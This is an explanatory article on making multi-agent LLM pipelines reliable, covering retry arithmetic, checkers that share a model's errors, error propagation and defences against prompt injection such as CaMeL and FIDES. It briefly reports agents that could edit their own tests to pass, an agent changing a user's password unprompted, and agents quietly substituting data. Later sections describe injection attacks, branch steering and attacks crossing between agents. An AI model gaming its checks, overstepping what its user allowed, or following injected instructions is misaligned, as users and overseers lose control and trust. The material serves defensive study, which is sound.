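The fourth is easy to overlook. If the reader corrects a wrong total by producing a new reply that omits the invoice number, that reply may still satisfy the reader's contract, even though the payment agent can no longer detect duplicates.

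Bhardwaj adds a fifth condition for combining probabilities, which is that the agents fail independently once the handoff has succeeded. Three components that each satisfy their contract 95% of the time then all satisfy their contracts 85.7% of the time (0.95³). If each of the two handoffs works 98% of the time, the figure falls to 82.3%.

Bhardwaj warns that this product is too optimistic when agents share a model, because they tend to fail together. But when every component in a chain must succeed, shared failures make the product too pessimistic. If the three components always fail on the same invoices, the chain works 95% of the time, and if they never fail on the same invoice, it works 85% of the time. The product assumes independent failures and falls near the bottom of that range. Shared failures reduce reliability when one component is supposed to catch or replace another's bad output.

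Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, tested the assumption that agents fail independently on 18,000 missions in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same model, both failed on 90.0% of the missions where either did. If each agent in such a pair fails 5% of the time, both fail on about 4.7% of missions, so the second agent would be almost worthless as a backup. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of missions.

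Some of that overlap may come from missions that were hard for any model. But the overlap shrank significantly when Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the second agent a different model. Using a different vendor's model made no further detectable difference.

### When the attempts run out

Every retry loop needs a rule for when to stop. An early example is *DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023), which added two kinds of check to DSPy, a framework for programming with language models. Both send a failed output back to the model with an error message. Developers use "Assert" for essential conditions and "Suggest" for others. When the retries run out, "Assert" halts the pipeline, while "Suggest" logs a warning and continues with the next step.

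With these checks, the share of a model's quizzes that were valid JSON, a standard data format, rose from 37.6% to 98.8%. Retrying works especially well here because a parser can determine with certainty whether text is valid JSON, so no malformed quiz gets through, however many times the model tries. A quiz in valid JSON can still contain wrong answers.

Leoveanu-Condrei's contract layer, by contrast, returns the raw output or a safe default when its attempts run out, instead of halting. Leoveanu-Condrei reports no experiments with the layer.

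The same layer can also ask a model to repair an input that fails a precondition. This is risky when the input is evidence. If someone uploads a holiday photograph instead of an invoice, a model told to supply the missing fields might invent a supplier and a total. The precondition would then pass, and the office would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) lets each contract specify its own response to a forbidden tool call. The default is to block the call, but a contract can instead redirect it to a safe alternative or refer it to a person.

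The best outcome data for corrective feedback come from *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 580 tasks such as managing calendars and handling customer orders. Before each tool call runs, three guardrails check for invalid arguments, skipped required tools, and irrelevant or redundant calls. If a guardrail finds a problem, the agent receives an explanation and may revise its plan up to twice. If the call still fails after that, the software blocks it permanently and sends a person the full history, including the guardrails' feedback.

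Without guardrails, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 completed 429 tasks correctly and failed 151. With them, it completed 30 of the tasks it had failed and failed two it had completed, which raised its success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. Chance variation between runs should produce about as many new failures as new successes, so it probably explains little of the gain. Across six models, guardrails raised the success rate by 2.8 to 7.7 percentage points, and they helped each model more than safety instructions in the prompt did.

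This is better evidence than a recovery rate, because Naik and colleagues scored whether the agent had finished the task correctly rather than whether it had satisfied the guardrail. However, the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the tasks, powered the guardrails and judged the results. Its verdicts matched people's on 56 of 60 sampled cases, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the guardrails. Even with feedback, four-fifths of the original failures remained.

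### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose the office's agent reads 70% of invoices correctly. A check passes 95% of the correct readings and 20% of the wrong ones, and the office pays whatever passes. On the first try:

- correct and passed: 0.70 × 0.95 = 66.5%
- wrong and passed: 0.30 × 0.20 = 6.0%

The office pays 72.5% of its invoices and holds the other 27.5%. If it allows up to three independent tries, it holds an invoice only when all three fail the check, which happens 0.275³ = 2.1% of the time. It then pays 97.9% of invoices, and the share of all invoices it pays wrongly rises to 8.1%.

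Allowing more tries increases the number of paid invoices, but the share of them with errors stays at 8.3% (6.0/72.5). Each try is independent and has the same odds, so an output that passes on the third try is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then up to N attempts deliver a correct output with probability

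(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the result cannot exceed a/s, and only a better agent or a better check can raise that limit. For the office, the limit is 0.665/0.725 = 91.7%.

Real invoices vary in difficulty, however. Suppose three-quarters of them are easy, and the agent reads these correctly 90% of the time. The rest are badly scanned, and it reads them correctly only 10% of the time. Its average accuracy is still 70%, and the first try gives the same results as before. But most of the easy invoices pass on the first try, so about two-thirds of the invoices that reach a second try are badly scanned.

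| | Paid | Paid wrongly | Share of payments that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 72.5% | 6.0% | 8.3% |
| Up to three tries, equal difficulty | 97.9% | 8.1% | 8.3% |
| Up to three tries, a quarter badly scanned | 90.3% | 11.8% | 13.1% |

Quality falls quickly with each retry, which the average doesn't show. Of the outputs that first pass on the second try, 26% are wrong, compared with 51% of those that first pass on the third. A pipeline should therefore record which attempt passed, and it could send outputs that passed on a retry to a clerk instead of treating them like first-time passes.

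How many tries are worthwhile depends on how harmful an error is. If a correct payment scores 1, a held invoice 0 and a wrong payment −4, an output that passes on the first try is worth 0.92 − 4 × 0.08, or about +0.6. One that passes on the second try is worth about −0.3, which is worse than holding the invoice, so the office should stop after one try.

This arithmetic covers retries that run the agent again without feedback. Feedback improves the odds if it gives the agent true information about the task, and worsens them if it mainly shows the agent how to pass the check. An office that uses feedback has to measure the error rate of the corrected outputs separately.

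### Experiments with imperfect checks

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same decline in real programs. They had models write code until it passed a benchmark's ordinary unit tests, then ran a much larger set of tests to check whether the passing programs were correct. As the number of attempts grew, a larger share of the passing programs was wrong, because the models solved the easy tasks early and the hard ones remained.

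When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation was free. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts at all. Stroebl and colleagues also found that some weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o however often they tried, because even their accepted programs were correct less often. The models are now old and the experiments cover only short coding tasks, but the limit on useful retries applies to any check that sometimes passes wrong outputs.

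*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the formula given earlier for retrying until an output passes to show why weak models do worse against the same check. If the check passes every correct output and 20% of wrong ones, 2% of the accepted outputs are wrong when the model is right 90% of the time, and 64% are wrong when it is right 10% of the time.

The check's miss rate also depends on the model. Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that pass the tests rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that are wrong. At those miss rates, if the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%, about 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the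 weak model's. The office should still measure its check's miss rate again whenever it changes the agent's model, since a rate measured on the old model's errors may be far too low.

Iyengar also shows how much less retries help when problems vary in difficulty. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves about a third of the problems.

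How strict a check should be depends on whether the agent can retry. On a set of software-repair tasks, an agent that made one attempt fixed 32.5% of the issues. Adding a model-based check at a fixed threshold cut this to 25.1%, because the check rejected some correct repairs and the agent could not try again. Iyengar's planner, which learns from a small labelled sample, used no check when the agent had one attempt, a lenient check for two attempts, and a stricter one for four or more. But these results score a held repair no better than a wrong one. For payments, where a wrong output does more harm than a held one, a strict check can be worthwhile even with a single attempt.

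### Checkers that share the producer's errors

All of these calculations treat the check's miss rate as known. A team can be badly misled if it measures that rate on one kind of error and then relies on the check to catch another, especially if the checker and the agent are the same model. Suppose the check in the office example passes 90% of the agent's wrong readings instead of 20%, because it misreads the same invoices. Errors then make up 29% of the payments, compared with 30% without a check.

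Adding more checkers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight model judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only about 14% would have passed that many judges.

Voting can amplify a shared error. A single call to a randomly chosen judge accepted wrong answers 50.7% of the time, and a majority vote over nine calls accepted them 53.4% of the time. Acceptance of correct answers also rose, from 93.1% to 95.5%, and the overall success rate hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised success by up to 4.8 percentage points. Voting corrects occasional lapses when most judges recognise a typical wrong answer,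 but it makes a wrong verdict more likely when most of them are fooled.

Developers can tell which situation they are in by labelling a sample of the agent's real outputs and counting how many of the wrong ones each checker accepts, alone and in combination. The results of Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest using a different model for the checker, but not assuming that a different vendor adds further protection. If a conventional program or an outside record can decide the question, it is often a better choice because it does not share the model's training.

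The checker must also be out of the agent's reach. A coding agent that can edit its own tests, for example, can make any program pass them. *Bounded Loops* (2026) argues that a contract for an agent must be a postcondition "adjudicated by a party the worker cannot reach", and that the check itself needs measuring.

The office's arithmetic check meets both requirements fairly well. The agent cannot change the parser, and the parser adds up the lines without calling a model. But the agent and the parser read the same page, so if a poor scan turns a 9 into a 4 in both a line and the printed total, the sums will agree and the office will pay the wrong amount. Checking the total against a purchase order from the office's own records would catch that error, because the purchase order doesn't depend on the scan.

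## A four-agent financial report: where the check is placed

A program can catch a wrong total by checking it against a purchase order only while the total is still a number the program can look up. Once another agent has turned the total into a percentage or a sentence, the program may have nothing to compare. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied this problem in a chain of four agents that writes financial reports. They compared checks at every handoff with a single check at the end.

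### From a wrong cost to an approved conclusion

In this pipeline, a researcher agent extracts figures from a company's filings, and an analyst computes growth rates and ratios from them. A writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the text the previous one wrote, so the reviewer cannot consult the filings.

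In Singh and Pawar's example, Boeing's cost of goods sold was $63.1 billion, but the researcher reports $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates that costs rose 8.3%, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain disruption, and the reviewer approves the reasoning. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion implies a cost of $65.7 billion the year before. Based on the example's figures, then, the report explains a rise in costs when they actually fell by about 4%.

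To measure how such errors travel, Singh and Pawar inserted 346 wrong numbers into the researcher's output across 140 questions about real company filings. They checked for the errors after each step without correcting any. GPT-4o, judging only whether the claims seemed plausible, found 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but 50.9% in the final report. A conventional program that compared the numbers with known correct values found 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report.

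Singh and Pawar conclude that each rewriting makes errors harder to detect, but some errors may have escaped detection because the writer left the figure out. In a later run without checks, only 60.7% of the wrong numbers reached the final report. That run used a different model for the agents, so the two sets of results are not exactly comparable. But if a similar share of wrong numbers was left out in the earlier run, GPT-4o found about the same share of the remaining errors at the end as at the start. Leaving out a wrong number can still do harm, because the 8.3% may stay in the report after the $71.2 billion is gone.

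### A check at the end and checks at every handoff

The main experiment compared three versions of the pipeline. Both versions with checks used the same conventional program to find wrong numbers.

| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of inserted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
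| Errors corrected in the final report | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The experiment does not isolate the effect of timing, although Singh and Pawar summarise the result as "When you verify matters more than whether you verify." The check at the end could detect an error but could not correct it or hold the report, while the checks at the handoffs passed corrections to the next agent. The end check therefore could not reduce the number of surviving errors, and the difference of 2.3 percentage points is presumably variation between runs.

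A fairer test would let the end check return the report to the writer with the correct values, or quarantine it for a person to review. This check would probably catch many of the remaining wrong numbers, since the program already has the correct ones. It would be less reliable for a growth rate whose source figure had disappeared, and a correction that late could mean rewriting the whole report. These are good reasons to check early, but nobody knows how much of the improvement from 58.4% to 16.2% came from where the check was placed.

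The program also had reference values, which most pipelines lack because finding those values is the agent's job. Singh and Pawar tested five models on the researcher's output without reference values. The errors were still plain numbers at that stage, and the models found between 51.4% and 87.0% of them. Wrong dollar amounts were harder to spot than wrong percentages, because a figure such as Boeing's costs can be wrong by 12.8% and still look plausible. A pipeline without reference values could catch more errors by making the researcher attach the passage that contains each figure, so that a program can compare the two.

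Every error in the experiment entered just after the researcher's step. A check at the first handoff can't catch a mistake that the analyst makes later, such as dividing by the wrong year's figure, so the results give little evidence of how many later checks a real pipeline needs.

### Multiplying the escape rates

Singh and Pawar also offer a formula for predicting how many errors survive. Each check has an escape rate, the share of errors that it misses. The first check caught 75.4% of the errors, the second 51.7% and the last 10.7%, which gives escape rates of 0.246, 0.483 and 0.893. If an error has to escape all three checks to survive, then

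P(survival) = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

The measured figure was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to matches that the program missed because an agent had rounded a number or changed its units.

A larger problem is that the multiplication assumes the checks miss errors independently. Together they caught 76.9% of the errors, only 1.5 percentage points more than the first check alone, so 23.1% escaped every check, more than twice the prediction. Some of these wrong numbers dropped out of the text without being caught, so fewer than 23.1% survived. If uncaught errors reach the final report as often as errors do in the pipeline without checks, about 14.0% should survive (0.231 × 0.607), which is closer to the measurement.

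The last check caught 10.7% of all 346 errors, which also makes errors in prose look harder to catch than they are. Only 24.6% of the wrong numbers were still in the text after the writer's step, and the check caught roughly 43% of those.

### What the next agent did with a correction

The checks marked wrong values, supplied the right ones and instructed the next agent to use them, but did not edit the text. The analyst often failed to make the corrections. Although the first check had flagged 75.4% of the errors, 70.2% of the wrong numbers were still present after the analyst's step, compared with 92.2% in the pipeline without checks. The analyst may have mentioned some of the wrong numbers only to reject them.

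After the writer's step, the share fell to 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without checks. The second check found almost no new errors, so it may have helped mainly by repeating corrections that the analyst had ignored. Singh and Pawar advise developers to prioritize the first check. That is sound advice for detecting such errors, but they never ran the first check alone, so they don't know how many corrections would have been lost without the second check's reminder.

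In 87 of the checks' 266 interventions, the wrong number was removed but not replaced with the correct one. A report might then discuss Boeing's rising costs without saying what they were. Singh and Pawar attribute these omissions to agents not following the instruction, and suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's context. Only one of the 266 interventions rejected a correct value, so false blocks were not the cause.

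A developer could go further and keep the figures in structured fields outside the prose. If the check has an authoritative value, the program can replace the wrong one before the next agent runs. If the check can detect only that the value is wrong, the program can put an explicit error in the field and require the writer to state that the figure is unavailable. Singh and Pawar did not test structured handoffs.

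The lower quality score for the pipeline with handoff checks is weak evidence that the checks made the report worse. The scorer judged internal consistency and had no correct values to compare against, so a fluent report built on the wrong figure of $71.2 billion could outscore an accurate one with a gap. The score also differed by 0.28 between the pipeline with no check and the one with an end check, even though the end check changed nothing in the report.

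### Contamination and team structure

Wrong numbers became rarer as they moved along Singh and Pawar's pipeline, but other kinds of error can spread. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) reports a test in which Wang planted false facts, preferences and instructions in the first of four agents, such as an instruction to always recommend Python. All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, and Wang ran each condition 100 times. Without checks, the contamination appeared in the planner's output in 40% of runs, the executor's in 47%, the specialist's in 72% and the validator's in 75%. An agent that adopts an instruction may apply it to everything it writes, whereas a single number can easily be left out of a summary.

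When a check at each boundary compared the outputs with references from before the contamination, none of the final outputs were contaminated. With a detector that looked for unusual behaviour, 4% were. At least one agent was still contaminated in 60% of runs with either kind of check, so the checks contained the contamination but did not prevent it.

Like Singh and Pawar, Wang did not test a correcting check at the end. Clean references are also hard to obtain, which limits both sets of results. In a separate test of eight models, Wang used a fresh model call to verify each answer without references. This reduced contamination by 20% to 79%, with a median of 36.5%.

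Agents can also work in teams instead of a chain. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four team structures in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. It reports an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for independent agents whose outputs the system simply joins, 7.8 for agents that debate as equals and 4.4 for agents under a coordinator that checks their work. The factor was 5.1 for a hybrid of debate and coordination.

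The 17-fold amplification factor for independent agents estimates the extra computation that coordination failures cause, not the increase in mistakes. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks on average, independent teams on 37.0% and coordinated teams on 46.3%. Independent teams therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as single agents, and coordinated teams failed about as often as single agents. The factor did not significantly predict performance after Kim and colleagues accounted for other measures.

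A coordinator can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) found that errors saturated quickly in teams with a central hub and accumulated more slowly in decentralised ones. The hub's effect probably depends on whether it checks what it forwards, since any mistake it passes on will reach every agent that relies on it.

### Recalling outputs derived from a rejected value

Sometimes an error in a pipeline comes to light only after other components have used the faulty output. Suppose the office's agent reads a total of 810 euros as 8,100 on Monday, and a clerk notices on Thursday. Correcting the total then does not recover the money the office has already paid, fix the monthly summary that includes the wrong amount, or remove the agent's stored conclusion that this supplier has raised its prices.

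Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, corrected a source fact in an agent's memory but left an outdated conclusion drawn from it. The agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly, and removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%.

The safest order is to withdraw everything derived from the bad value before repairing any of it, so that no consumer uses it in the meantime. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this, then rebuilds what it can from valid sources and releases only the versions that pass validation. Six existing memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items in use. But withdrawal can leave many items unavailable. After a correction, *MEMOREPAIR* could restore only 45.1% of the candidates for repair on one benchmark and 33.1% on another.

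Much of what a recall withdraws may be correct. In Chae and colleagues' tests, only about a quarter of the conclusions derived from a corrected fact were wrong. The office, for example, might refer an invoice to a manager if the total exceeds 1,000 euros or the vendor is new. If the vendor is new, correcting the total from 8,100 to 810 euros does not change the decision. Databases have long handled this with an algorithm called Delete and Rederive, which deletes everything that might be affected and then restores whatever still has support. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites the algorithm as a precedent for agents.

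The right treatment also depends on the kind of output. In *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for agents that share a memory, retracting a belief revokes the beliefs derived from it and quarantines summaries until someone rebuilds them. The system marks reversible actions for compensation and records irreversible ones as leaked. The office would revoke the conclusion about prices, hold the monthly summary and record the payment as leaked, since the money has already gone.

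All of this requires a record of what each output used. Li and colleagues note that their system never repairs unrecorded derivations. When the records are incomplete, *REVISE* (2026), a recovery method for agent workflows, reruns all the later steps or restarts the workflow. Singh and Pawar's pipeline would need to do the same, because its agents exchange plain text and nothing links the 8.3% to the $71.2 billion.

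Even with good records, a narrow repair can leave problems behind. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 150 cases in which a faulty memory had already misled an agent. Deleting the retrieved memories and asking again fixed 34.0% of the answers, while tracing the fault and rerunning selected steps fixed 85.3%. But 26.6% of those fixed answers went wrong again when the agent reused the repaired memory. Rerunning about three-quarters of all steps cut this to 7.1% but took four times as many model calls.

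Rebuilt outputs need checking too. In *Structure Before Intelligence*, Acharya, Al Amin and Qin (2026) planted faults in scientific workflows that should have produced 120 results. Stopping everything at the first failed check released 48 valid results, while holding only the affected branch released 64, and neither policy released an invalid one. Recomputing failed steps by fixed rules, without extra validation, released 83 valid results and 37 invalid ones. Validating every result before release yielded 112 valid results and no invalid ones.

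That last policy also retracted seven valid results. The late notices identified a workflow step rather than a particular version of its output, so they recalled results that already used the replacement. The office's recall should therefore specify Monday's reading of the invoice, or it will also withdraw everything based on the corrected total.

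## CaMeL: keeping untrusted output from choosing actions

Isolation limits in advance which actions an output may cause, because recalling a bad output cannot recover money that has already left the bank. It matters most when someone causes a fault deliberately. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker puts instructions in a document or web page, and a model that reads the text follows them as if its user had written them.

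Many defences use a filter or a second model to look for suspicious text, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter misses 1% of attempts, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. This is why *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security. Attackers who study a filter can succeed much more often than those who try at random. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which attacks bypassed one combination of defences every time and twelve others with similar ease.

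### The two-model pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees emails, web pages or other untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is conventional software, runs the tools and stores their results in variables.

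Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email. The privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarise it. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that $VAR2 is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to display $VAR2. An instruction hidden in the email could corrupt the summary, but it could not make the assistant delete anything.

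Despite the name, this pattern is isolation rather than output quarantine, because the controller displays every summary, good or bad. Willison allowed the privileged model to see an answer only after the controller has confirmed that it belongs to a fixed set of categories.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and makes the assistant less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model also defeats it.

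### One request through CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a further weakness. In one example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. Bob's email address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes to find the address, so if someone has tampered with them, it may return the wrong address. The privileged model would then send the document there without seeing the address.

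Their system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. Willison explains how it works. First, the privileged model turns the user's request, and nothing else, into a program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program for Bob's document might be:

```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes, type=Email)
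title    = ask_quarantined("Which document?", notes, type=Text)
document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

CaMeL's interpreter then runs the program line by line. When the quarantined model looks for Bob's address, its reply must have the type the program requested, so a paragraph of instructions cannot take the place of an address.

The interpreter also attaches labels, called capabilities, to every value to record its source and who may read it. `address` carries the label of `notes` because it came from them, and `document` also depends on `notes` through `title`.

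Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these labels against the user's policy. The policy might always let the assistant read notes but let it send email only to trusted recipients. If a recipient's address is unknown, CaMeL can hold the email and ask the user.

Text in the notes cannot add a sixth line to the program. In Weng and colleagues' terms, the choice of tool is capability-bound, while the choice of address is only code-checked.

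### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and chat applications, with attacks hidden in the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but that this version completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. The rival system presented in the paper completed 59. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67% for CaMeL, so the rate probably depends heavily on the model and the set-up.

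In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison by running the same five models with and without CaMeL. They rebuilt AgentDojo so that one agent delegates work to several specialised agents, each with its own copy of CaMeL. They ran each model on 949 attacked tasks in each configuration.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
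|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

On AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about managing industrial equipment, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

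With CaMeL, GPT-5.5 therefore completed fewer tasks and gained no measured security. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks and doesn't test against an attacker who adapts. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) notes that OpenAI's automated attack system consistently got past GPT-5.5's defences. The case for using CaMeL with strong models rests on what its design makes impossible, which a benchmark of old attacks cannot measure.

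Most of the lost tasks failed because CaMeL commits to a plan before it reads any tool results. An ordinary agent can add a step when a result shows that it needs one, but CaMeL can follow only the branches already in its program. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than lighter defences, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool requests.

Planning ahead is even harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes branches for situations the agent might meet, such as a cookie banner. Its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models.

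### Wrong values and missing policies

A fixed plan prevents new actions but does not protect the values used in the planned ones. Type checks don't catch this problem, because a wrong email address still has the type "email address". In the office example, a total of 8,100 would pass as easily as 810. Peters-Gill and colleagues and Foerster and colleagues both ran CaMeL without security policies, so their results show the effect of fixing the plan alone.

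False values can also determine which branch of the program runs. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". If the office's plan pays urgent invoices today and queues the rest, a supplier can get paid sooner by marking every invoice urgent.

Unintentional errors get through in the same way. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the exact machine or dates requested, so it returned data for similar ones. The parent agent's program continued because nobody had written a check for this substitution. An ordinary postcondition, such as "returned dates = requested dates", would have caught it.

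Policies can catch some wrong values, but someone has to write and maintain those policies. Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that users asked for approval too often will approve everything. Even Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, finds such policies hard to think through.

The office would also find policies hard to write. If it paid only totals from trusted sources, it would block every invoice, because every total comes from a supplier. If it trusted totals from approved vendors, it would let the 8,100 total through, which a policy based on the purchase-order check would catch.

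### Labels for trust, readers and type

Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, defines such labels mathematically. An integrity label is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U). A value derived from both kinds is untrusted:

T ⊔ U = U

A confidentiality label is the set of people who may read a value. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both:

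{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}

One policy permits consequential actions, such as payments, only when all the data involved is labeled trusted. Another permits the agent to send data only to people who may read it. The second policy would stop the agent from sending Bob's document to a stranger, whatever the meeting notes contained. It would not stop the agent from sending the document to the wrong colleague if that colleague had permission to read it.

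FIDES plans one action at a time, so it can adapt more than CaMeL. It hides untrusted results in variables, and the planner may open one if it needs to. Once it does, everything the planner produces counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions.

The planner can avoid this by asking a quarantined model a narrow question about the hidden text. FIDES can include the answer's type in its label, because the type can limit how much information the answer carries. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit and a choice among k options at most log₂ k bits, while free text has no such limit. A policy can then let a yes-or-no answer influence an action but block free text from doing so. One bit is too little to carry an instruction, though the answer can still be wrong.

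On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its policies were off and none when they were on. The cost in completed tasks was large:

| Tasks completed without an attack | Ordinary agent | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|
| Email and files | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3% | 47.6% |

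Most of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policy forbids. For a user who wanted a genuine bill paid, this is still a false block.

The policies also allow poor decisions. In one test, the agent changed a user's password because the amount of a transaction looked suspicious, without reading the transaction's description, which was hidden in a variable. Every label was trusted, so the policy allowed the change.

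When a policy blocks an action, FIDES reports this to the planner, which can try another route. Retrying is safer with FIDES than with a model-based check, because a program computes the verdict from labels the model cannot edit. But Kolluri and colleagues found that in most failed runs the agent kept attempting forbidden actions and made no progress.

### Reducing the cost

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair to isolation. The comparison is between a protected agent that gets no human help and an unprotected one that acts without permission, but many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action. Labels can reduce these requests because the agent needs approval only when an action would break a policy.

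Prudentia builds on FIDES and tells the planner what the policies are, so that the planner opens untrusted text only when necessary. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed fewer approvals across all the tasks it completed (19.2 against 36.8).

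Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. An email with ten tasks needs one decision instead of ten. But a user who overlooks one bad item in the email authorises it along with the other nine. The experiments treat every user judgement as correct, so they do not measure this risk.

Another way to reduce the drawbacks of labeling is to attach fewer labels. By default, a model's output inherits the labels of everything the model read, including text that had no effect on the answer. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs affected the output and drops the labels of the rest. On AgentDojo, it removed more unnecessary labels than most alternatives and let no attack through an integrity policy. But it also dropped the labels from a small fraction of the attack-related data, which the default rule would have kept labeled.

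These ideas are starting to reach developers. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework in May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### Labels lost between agents

The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests all crossed from one agent to another. The parent agent had put untrusted text from a tool into its instructions to a second agent, whose planner treated the whole message as a trusted request from its user. As with Bhardwaj's chained contracts, each agent followed its own rules, but the first did not guarantee what the second assumed.

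Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The data travels in variables that keep their labels and that the second planner cannot read. No attack succeeded against any of the five models. On AssetOpsBench, the task completion rate fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, and by 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

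*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal theory of information flow in agents, criticizes CaMeL's interpreter because it can leave a value labelled "trusted" when an untrusted condition determined it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge this criticism. CaMeL's retries can also leak information, because whether an attempt fails may depend on hidden data, and repeated attempts reveal more of it. Multi-CaMeL avoids this leak by not retrying.

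### Separating judgement from authority

Many pipelines use one agent to review another's work, and the reviewer's approval triggers the action. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the reviewer fails, using a pipeline built in LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator and finally an executor, which can change a database of email records.

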